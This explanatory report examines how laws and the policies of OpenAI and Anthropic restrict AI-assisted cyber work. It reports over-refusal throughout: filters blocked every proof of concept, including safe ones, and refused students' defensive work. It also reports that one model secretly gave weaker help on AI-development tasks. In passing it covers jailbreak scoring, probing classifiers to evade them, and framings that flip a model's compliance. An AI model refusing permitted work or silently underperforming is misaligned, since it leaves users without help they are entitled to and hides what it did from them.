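In March 2027, a developer would have 72 hours after learning of a reportable attack to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California. All three states require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries.

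The penalties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as a company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but none of the laws sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. This matters for cyber risk because a small company with one very capable model may have fewer people watching it.

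### What the states leave to the developer

Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds a company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company responds when a model reaches a threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

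The company sets its own thresholds. For example, a developer could define a model as dangerous only if it can shut down a national power grid without help. An outside expert might think this threshold far too high, but the company could comply by publishing it, testing against it and doing what it had promised. The Illinois auditors will check compliance with the statute, which does not set a cyber threshold either, but they could still embarrass a company that had not put its written controls into practice.

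A law like this also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was in compliance. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny any investigation.

These laws do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A developer could still release a model it judged catastrophically dangerous if the developer's framework allowed that. New York and Illinois will require large developers to submit a disclosure statement before operating there, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details.

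### "Cyber offence" in the EU's code

The European Union defines the danger by how much a model helps attackers, whether or not a human supervises the model. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold but below the American one. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

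The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, including "cyber offence". The code describes this as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can add to the risk by making attacks much easier for people with little skill or greatly increasing the damage that skilled attackers can do. The code's examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically, generating exploits and scaling up attacks.

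A gang that supervised its model closely would therefore still be relevant to the assessment. But the code gives no number for "large-scale", and each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model, and they must usually bring in independent evaluators. Officials therefore see reasoning that an American developer could mostly keep to itself.

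The AI Act's thresholds for reporting harm are also much lower than those in the American states. Its definition of a serious incident includes one death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code asks for a first report within two days for such disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital and one patient died, the provider would probably have to report it in Europe, but probably not in California unless the criminal or the developer had lost control of the model.

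Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider for breaching the Act, but not merely for declining to sign the code.

It is unclear whether these rules covered the Hugging Face attack. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had only just launched GPT-5.6 Sol and was using both models in an internal test. Data-protection law is clearer. HSF Kramer explains that under UK and EU rules, a breach of personal data can be reportable even when there is no human attacker. The duty to report falls mainly on the organisation that held the data, which in this case was the victim.

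### "Cyber-surveillance items" in EU export law

The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) contains the same Wassenaar-based entries on intrusion software as the US control list. It also has its own category of "cyber-surveillance items", which are dual-use items specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

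A system that only analyses data can still be a cyber-surveillance item. If a company in Milan built an AI system for police forces that secretly sorted the intercepted messages of chosen people, it would probably qualify, although it would fall outside the US entry on mass surveillance equipment. A general-purpose model would not qualify, even if a police force used it for the same job, because European Commission guidelines from 2024 say covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's design. An agent that breaks into factories to sabotage machines would fall outside the definition because it doesn't monitor people.

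An item in this category that is not on the control list needs an export license only in some cases. If a national authority tells the Milan company that its system may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, the company must get a license before exporting it. If the company discovers this through its own checks, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. The regulation leaves exporters to investigate their own customers, which works much better for a vendor that sells to twenty police forces than for an AI provider with millions of accounts.

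The regulation also counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. This wording seems to fit hosted access better than the American rules do, but under both it is unclear whether users who never receive a copy of the model are covered.

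## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell users about restricted cyber work

The American state laws leave each developer to set its own threshold for dangerous cyber capability, and the EU's code leaves much of that choice to the companies that signed it. So OpenAI and Anthropic write most of the rules that users encounter. They publish frameworks for grading their models, policies that bind their customers, and help pages that explain both. Users whose requests fail usually see only a sentence or two, from which they need to learn what triggered the block, whether the law or the company requires it, whether a different model is now answering, and where to complain.

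### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI grades its models against its *Preparedness Framework*, which it first published in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has two levels for cybersecurity.

A model reaches High if it removes an existing bottleneck to carrying out cyber operations at scale. Either of these abilities is enough:

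- automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets;
- automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

A model reaches Critical if it can do either of the following:

- with the right tools and no human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

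OpenAI may release models at the High or Critical level, but it commits to having adequate safeguards before release and, for Critical models, during development as well.

In December 2025 OpenAI described its High capability level more loosely. A model would qualify if it could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites, which is easier than automating an intrusion. By then OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach High. Scores on its capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

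GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first that the company "treated as" High, to use its own phrase. OpenAI called the approach precautionary, and applied the safeguards for High without claiming to have proved that the model met the definition.

OpenAI used similar reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on its own tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release.

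"Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for a definition this hard to test. Astra's later success on AISI's Zero Energy network closely resembles the second route to Critical, although no human was defending that network. Irregular's tests are evidence against Astra reaching Critical by the first route, because it solved none of the hardest challenges. A company that waited to be certain the model was Critical would probably have released it under the rules for High.

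OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives another definition, apparently written with European law in mind. It lists "cyber offense" as a systemic risk, in wording very close to the EU code's. That code covers help to people with little skill, so a model could be relevant to the European definition even if it were far from able to attack a hardened target unaided.

The levels in these definitions determine which models get extra monitoring. Automated classifiers then select which requests to stop, so a user can't tell from the definitions whether a particular request is allowed. OpenAI classes GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and applies additional safeguards to both levels, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, its page for programmers who connect their own software to its models.

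### What happened to flagged GPT-5.3-Codex users

When classifiers detected suspicious activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent the request to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warned that this could happen to legitimate security work and to work unrelated to security. The company expected to reroute only a very small portion of traffic.

OpenAI began rerouting requests before most users could see that it was happening. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about it, and OpenAI promised to add one to its other programs within days. Until then, developers using those programs had to check the request logs to learn which model had answered. Those who didn't might easily have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was worse than advertised.

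Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute every request from a user's account until the restriction ended or the user joined the trusted-access programme, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). Vaughan also cites dozens of false-positive reports from developers on Codex's GitHub page. These reports show that false positives occurred but not how common they were, since people who are never flagged don't file reports.

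A software bug may have caused some of the false flags. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that a bug had mistakenly flagged users for cyber abuse, that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it, and that most people did not need to do anything. If this single account is right, it would explain some of the confusion, because users could not tell from the message whether a bug or a deliberate restriction had caused it.

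When OpenAI launched trusted access that month, it warned that developers and security professionals might face disruption while it calibrated its classifiers. To regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex at once, users had to verify their identity, a fairly demanding step for someone who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would not suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of restricting accounts.

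### How the messages changed with GPT-5.6

By late June 2026 OpenAI had changed the procedure for its GPT-5.6 models, according to a help page from OpenAI. In Codex, a flagged request now goes roughly like this:

1. The user sees "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time."
2. A further automated check runs while she waits.
3. If the answer passes, it continues on the model she chose. If it fails, she sees "This content can't be shown."
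4. The first message may also offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without this extra check.

The last step corrects the worst feature of the February system. OpenAI now lets users decide whether to switch models and promises that this control will not switch models without telling them.

Some older versions of the programs displayed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The new wording is less informative in one respect, because it does not identify the subject that triggered the check. OpenAI runs the same check on biological requests, so a user who had asked about both subjects would not know which one had caused the delay.

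If OpenAI's classifiers flag many of a user's recent requests as risky, OpenAI may check everything on the account for a while when the user is working with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the two larger models. A penetration tester who spent Monday on exploits could see a safety message on Tuesday while drafting an invoice. The checks stop when her recent activity no longer meets the criteria, but new flags extend the period, and OpenAI gives no fixed length.

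OpenAI tells users that a notice does not by itself mean they have broken its usage policies. It recommends asking for a defensive outcome and leaving out unnecessary exploit details, but says that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. Both statements make sense if the policy and the classifier are separate. The classifier may stop a request that the policy allows, and a clearer version may then get through. But a user who sees only "This content can't be shown" cannot tell whether the policy forbids her request or the classifier stopped one that the policy allows.

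Companies that build products on OpenAI's models instead get an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which shows that the reason is a cybersecurity policy. Suppose a software firm runs a customer-service assistant for 300 shops, and one shopkeeper uses it to probe other people's websites. If the firm has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may temporarily cut off all 300 shops. If it has, OpenAI can suspend only that shopkeeper, after human review and warnings. The firm can contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

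### Trusted access at OpenAI

In February OpenAI called its programme for security professionals Trusted Access for Cyber. By late 2026 it had become part of Daybreak, which has two tiers. The table gives the main cases from OpenAI's description of how its models treat each kind of user.

| Access | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Models specialised in cyber work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
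| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply for it. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key (a small device plugged in or tapped to sign in). OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to meet the account-security requirements.

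An individual with Blue access gets no extra help from Astra, because access depends on the model's level as well as the person's trustworthiness. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on Astra.

OpenAI's restrictions on cyber activity depend largely on whether the user has permission. Its Cyber Abuse Policy bars users from compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system, and the ban includes dual-use activity "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Most of this resembles the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the intent clause goes further, since a tester with a valid contract could still break the policy by planning to misuse what she finds.

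Approved users can still be refused. Daybreak is off by default, so a newly approved tester may keep getting the standard refusals until an administrator enables it and the tester turns it on. With GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI also stopped automatically applying a member's highest tier to requests from other software, so work that succeeded on an earlier model could fail if a company switched without changing its settings. OpenAI tells members who still see a safety message to check their account, model and product, and then contact support.

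### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids users to "discover or exploit vulnerabilities" in a system without its owner's authorization. It prohibits unauthorized access, malware, denial-of-service attacks, tools that compromise many systems at once, and interference with critical infrastructure. Anthropic added the section on attacking computers and networks in an update that took effect in September 2025, after finding people using its models for malicious purposes.

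An exception allows legal security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, including under a bug bounty programme. The hired specialist from the library example would comply with this policy and the thief would not, even if they typed the same words.

Anthropic also tells users that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of its policy. Users who do violate the policy may get a warning or lose their accounts. The distinction matters for Anthropic's most capable public model, where the company deliberately blocks some work that its policy permits.

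### One model, two sets of safeguards

Like the earlier pairs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't grade the danger in levels here. Its help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, describes the aim as blocking "Mythos-level capabilities", so the standard is what Anthropic's own strongest model can do.

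In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers were meant to stop. It divides cyber work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, denial of service, malware, hiding from antivirus products, controlling hacked machines | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, attacking passwords, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
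| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, studying logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

This is far more informative than any message users get when a request is blocked. The first category includes hiding from antivirus products, which is also part of the definition of intrusion software in the US export rules. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things in this category, but it blocks these activities because they help attackers much more.

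Anthropic writes that work in the second category is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and with what authorization. Fable can't check either, so the classifiers block authorized specialists as well as attackers.

The line between the second and third categories is the hardest for a user to apply. Whether Fable should help find a flaw depends on whether other widely available models could find it, and nobody knows that before finding it. The line also moves as competitors catch up, so a request to find a type of flaw that only Fable could spot in July might be permitted by December.

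Anthropic used the same moving baseline in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. Its example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a reasonable way to rate damage, but a harder rule to follow for users who want to know in advance what they may ask.

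### The safety margin and the people it caught

Anthropic knew that Fable 5 would refuse harmless requests. It gave the model a larger "safety margin" than any before it, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic wrote in its 9 June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

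An average over all users can be low even if the classifiers often interrupt security professionals. If 3% of sessions were about security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

CSO, a trade publication for security managers, quoted an early and fairly credible complaint from Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. He found that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic classed incident response as benign in the list it published in July, so at least some of these handoffs were mistakes by the company's own standard.

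The Context (2026) quotes the message as saying that safety measures had flagged the request "for cybersecurity or biology topics", and mentions a user who had only asked the model to read a blog post. She couldn't tell which of the two subjects had caused the block, let alone which sentence. The cause may not have been anything she typed, because Anthropic's classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A blog post that describes an attack can therefore trigger a block by itself.

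Anthropic had similar trouble before Fable. In April, the security researcher Helton (2026) described in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, blocked a question about new options for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. The word "violative" in his title sounds like an accusation, but under Anthropic's policy a block alone does not show a violation.

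The most serious complaint was about a restriction that users could not see. Fortune (2026) reported that, at launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker help with some work on building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company's cyber and biology blocks came with a visible notice, but once people knew that a model might secretly give weaker help in one field, it was harder to trust a poor answer in any other.

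Anthropic reversed this within days. Its developer account announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. It also promised to tune the cyber and biology classifiers and called the false alarms frustrating. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that national security was part of the reason for the AI-development limits, because the company did not want Claude to help adversaries improve their chips. No law required these limits. The day after that report, a government order took both models offline, and a user who had followed the news could easily have confused this legal restriction with the company's own limits.

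### What Anthropic changed

When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, its cyber safeguards were stricter because of the new classifier that stopped Amazon's technique. Anthropic loosened its rules over the following months.

Claude Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable 5, has the same cyber safeguards except that it permits work on vulnerabilities in source code, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic's user-facing page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, adds that Opus 5 still hands over requests to scan compiled programs, write exploits or carry out penetration tests to another model. This is a sensible distinction because someone who has the source code often owns the software or works on it, while an attacker frequently has only the compiled program. Open-source software is an exception, since anyone can read its code.

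In Anthropic's early testing on its own products, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of the eliminated blocks had been mistakes, and users can't verify the company's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

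Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before answering if they concern biology, distillation or AI development, because its false-positive rates are lowest in those areas. It does not charge for cyber requests refused at that stage, so it evidently expected, at least in September 2026, to refuse those wrongly more often.

### Who can get the fuller version

Security professionals who need more than Fable offers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so verified users have to switch to one of those models. It has three tiers. According to *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand. Anthropic sets no target for Specialized Access.

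The rules are hard on people who work alone. If the library's specialist were a freelancer, she could get only Anthropic's Defense Access as an individual, which covers checking vulnerabilities but not penetration testing. That access is for her own security work and independent bug hunting, so testing for a client would need a separate approval. If she set up a company, it could qualify for Red Team Access if it had recently been credited with discovering a published vulnerability. Without that or equivalent proof, the company would have to be at least a year old and have two certified testers. OpenAI's Red tier would also be closed to her as an individual, although a company with Red access may test systems it doesn't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it.

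Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and extortion. A company could legally test whether its own website would survive a flood of traffic, but it could not use Claude to generate that traffic.

Applicants may also fail for reasons that have little to do with their skills. An October version of Anthropic's programme page lists the legal environment an organisation operates in, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could force the organisation to share its access. Anthropic applies more caution to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are roughly the concerns behind the Commerce Department's letters in June. Unlike export rules, the page does not include a list of countries.

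Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Help Net Security reports that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. Anthropic seems willing to relax its checks on users when the product limits what they can do.

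The help pages are not always updated to reflect these changes. The Opus page tells blocked users that Opus 5.5 is not available in the Cyber Verification Program, but the programme's own page lists it. A user who relied on the Opus page would give up on access she could have had.

### What a blocked user can find out

The table compares the main notices. A user can find more on the help pages, but only if she looks for them.

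| Notice | Does it identify the activity? | Law or company policy? | Is another model answering? | How to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "additional safety checks" | No | Not stated | Only if the user chooses GPT-5.6 Luna | Thumbs-down, or contact support after repeated blocks |
| OpenAI, "This content can't be shown" | No | Not stated | No | The same |
| OpenAI, error `cyber_policy` | Only the field | Policy, judging by the code | No | Contact support |
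| Anthropic, Fable's switch to Opus | Only "cybersecurity or biology" in June 2026 | Not stated | Yes, with a label on the answer | Feedback in the app, or an appeal form for programmers |

Anthropic is clearest about the change of model. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the chat instead. Programmers have to set up automatic switching themselves. Until they do, a refused request returns the usual success code and a stop reason, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat an empty reply as a real one.

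None of the notices in the table explicitly states whether the law requires the block. This omission would be the easiest to fix, because every block except the June shutdown has resulted from company policy.

The appeal routes are mostly ways to send feedback. OpenAI warns that a thumbs-down does not immediately lift checks on an account. If clearly harmless work is repeatedly blocked, it asks users to send support the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. Neither company promises flagged users a decision by a set date, although Anthropic sets target times for applicants to its verification programme.

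### Why the wording stays vague

Notices are probably vague because exact ones would help people get around the rules. If a message identified the phrase that had triggered it, an attacker could change one phrase at a time until the request went through. Anthropic charges for some refused requests to discourage this kind of probing, or in its words, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". But neither company says in its help pages that it keeps notices short to prevent evasion.

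The reasons they do give are uncertainty and speed. OpenAI told GPT-5.3-Codex users that it was still calibrating its classifiers. Anthropic calls Fable's safeguards "intentionally broad" and has explained the choice most fully for biology. It said that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. It then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from outside experts, to specify in more detail which harmless work is exempt. It gave a similar reason for its cyber safeguards, saying it accepted more false alarms so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

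There is probably a technical reason too. A classifier learns from examples and produces something like a score, so the company may not know which sentence pushed a particular request past the threshold. The company could still report the category the classifier assigned, if the classifier distinguishes categories reliably.

The risk of evasion is a good reason to hide only the exact phrase that triggered a block, not the category. Anthropic has already published its four categories with dozens of examples. A notice that read "penetration testing, blocked on this model under company policy" would give an attacker almost no new information, and the library's specialist would not have to wonder whether she had broken the law.

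## Defensive requests that get refused, and one request under every rule

A vague notice does little harm if it seldom reaches people doing legitimate work. The companies' published estimates cover all their users together, so they don't show how often legitimate users receive one. Outside researchers have tried to measure this by sending models large sets of security requests and counting the refusals.

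### Models that refuse every proof of concept

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, ran the test closest to ordinary security work. They collected 430 known vulnerabilities, most of them from real software, and gave ten models three separate tasks for each one:

- find and explain the flaw in the code;
- write a proof of concept, given a description of the flaw;
- write an exploit that achieves something an attacker would want, such as stealing data.

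Proofs of concept vary in how much they help an attacker, so three security experts rated each one from 1 (it only shows that the flaw exists) to 4 (an attacker could use it almost unchanged). The researchers treated the 157 requests rated 1 or 2 as safe and the 273 rated 3 or 4 as risky. To check the scale, they gave finished proofs of concept to two open-weight models and asked them to build exploits. With a proof of concept rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one.

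Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including all 157 safe ones. They were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra. On the analysis tasks, Astra refused only 5 of 430 requests, while the overall figures for Opus 5.5 imply that it refused about half. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused safe proofs of concept more often than risky ones, at 93% and 76%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused risky ones more often than safe ones, but it refused only 13% of the risky ones and 4% of the safe ones.

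Almost all of the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from providers' filters, including automatic switches to another model, rather than from the models themselves. A filter that stops everything resembling an exploit would produce this pattern and explain why refusals didn't depend on how dangerous a particular proof of concept was.

The filters sometimes acted too late to be useful. Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already saved a working proof of concept or exploit when the refusal came. A defender who sees the refusal may not look for the saved file, but an attacker probably will.

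The three open-weight models, all Chinese, each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests. They also completed roughly 60% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check, so an attacker refused by a closed model could use one of them instead. Defenders have also turned to open-weight models after refusals. Saebo and colleagues report that when frontier agents refused critical defensive work after the July attack on Hugging Face, its engineers switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves.

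The researchers ran each task once, so they could not measure how much chance affected the answers. Pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky. The researchers also counted a switch to a weaker model as a refusal, so some Opus 5.5 users making the same requests would still have received an answer from Opus 5.

### Whether it helps to say you have permission

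The obvious response to a refusal is to explain that the work is legitimate. The best-known evidence suggests that this can make matters worse.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which refused 12.2% of requests overall. The rate was 30.5% for prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (tightening a computer's settings against attack) and none of the requests to analyse logs.

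Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the student was on the "blue team" of defenders, and 11.6% of other prompts. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie about their purpose.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures have several weaknesses. The researchers found refusals by searching for set phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. Their list of authorization phrases includes the word "defender", which would also match Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. Students who mentioned permission may have been asking for riskier things. The researchers tried to rule this out by removing the claims of permission and asking again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But they appear to have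 rewritten only the prompts that models had refused. Models vary in their answers, so repeating those prompts unchanged would probably have reduced refusals too. All three models date from 2024.

Saebo and colleagues tested newer models on 50 of their tasks by adding a short introduction to each request. The user claimed to be a student, a member of the software's security team, a penetration tester with written authorization, or a researcher running a benchmark. The introductions made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 or DeepSeek. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests with an introduction (between 37.0% and 50.7%) than without one (53.4%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests with an introduction (between 20.8% and 50.6%) than without one (54.5%).

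Another experiment seems to contradict this. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models attacked the same vulnerable system 400 times under a prompt describing an authorized penetration test, and any model that refused went ahead after one reminder that the work was authorized. But the experiment included no runs without the claim of authorization, so it can't show that the claim caused the models to comply. Three of the models were Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and a small open-weight model, which are far from the frontier systems with the strictest filters.

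Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found this kind of inconsistency when they gave three frontier models the same instructions to search cloud storage for passwords, copy them and delete the logs. All three models refused when the instructions followed one introduction and complied when they followed another. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, the researchers, most of them at the testing company Irregular, therefore want filters to ignore a request's stated purpose and judge its technical content and likely value to defenders. They rate scanning a private codebase for common flaws as a minimal contribution to an attack, but consider the contribution meaningful if the model also writes an exploit for each flaw.

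This rule makes sense for text that anyone can type, since an attacker can easily lie, but it also disregards an honest engineer's permission. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors that look for harmful requests in a model's internal activity. At their set thresholds, the main detectors blocked most harmless requests that closely matched harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the results do not estimate how often ordinary users would face false alarms. The paper suggests giving the system verified evidence of who owns the target and what role the user has.

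*1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook an agent's own files for untrusted code that needed a malware check, and refused to edit them. Its developers added a statement to every prompt that the files belonged to the agent, but did not measure how much it helped.

Verified access has a much clearer effect than anything a user can write in a prompt, judging by Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 with and without Red Team Access.

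### Nobody seems to have tested whether users understand the notices

Studies of how people react to AI refusals mostly measure feelings. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment with about 600 people, found that they viewed refusals less negatively when given an explanation. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares how users perceive different styles of refusal and which they prefer. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on 53 surveys and 16 interviews about refusals in mental-health conversations.

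No published study appears to measure whether people who receive a cybersecurity notice can tell what the provider has restricted, whether a law is involved, or what to do next. An explanation could make people feel better and still leave them wrong about all three. Such a study would be fairly cheap, since it needs only the real messages and a short questionnaire.

### One engineer's request

Suppose a Canadian engineer works in Minneapolis, on a work visa, for a company that makes ordering software for hospitals. She asks a hosted model to find a flaw in the company's own source code and write a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real. She has good reason to want proof, since every frontier model tested in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of sound code samples as vulnerable.

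The table applies each definition to her request.

| Rule | What it regulates | Effect on her request | Could she know beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion-software entries | Certain tools and technology, possibly including some model output | None, because the entries require no license for Canada | Yes, the text is public |
| ECCN 4E091, until November 2026 | Model weights | None, because she never receives the weights | Yes |
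| Covered-frontier-model designation | The model | It does not forbid the request, but could delay her access to a new model | No, the threshold is classified |
| Letter of 12 June | Two named models, according to the user's nationality | Anthropic needed a license to serve her, if online use is an export | No, the letter was private and took effect at once |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The act of accessing a computer | Lawful on the company's own test system with its permission | Yes, by asking her employer |
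| State frontier-AI laws | The developer, and harm involving its model | None on her | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code | The model's provider | None on her | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy and safeguards | Her conduct, and separately the request and answer | The policy allows it, but safeguards may stop the proof of concept | The policy, yes; a block, no |
| OpenAI's policy and safeguards | Her conduct, and separately the request and answer | The same, and the proof of concept probably needs Daybreak Red | The policy, yes; a block, no |

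Her nationality helps her under the ordinary export rules, although it hurts her under the June letter. If she were Indian, the intrusion-software entries would raise more questions, because the model's explanation might count as controlled technology. The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure would probably still protect her, since her employer is responsible for fixing the flaw.

Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a license to answer her on Fable 5, but not to answer an American colleague at the next desk who sent an identical request about the same file. She had broken no rule, because the duty to get a license fell on Anthropic. In practice, both lost access to the model that evening, but they could have used Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

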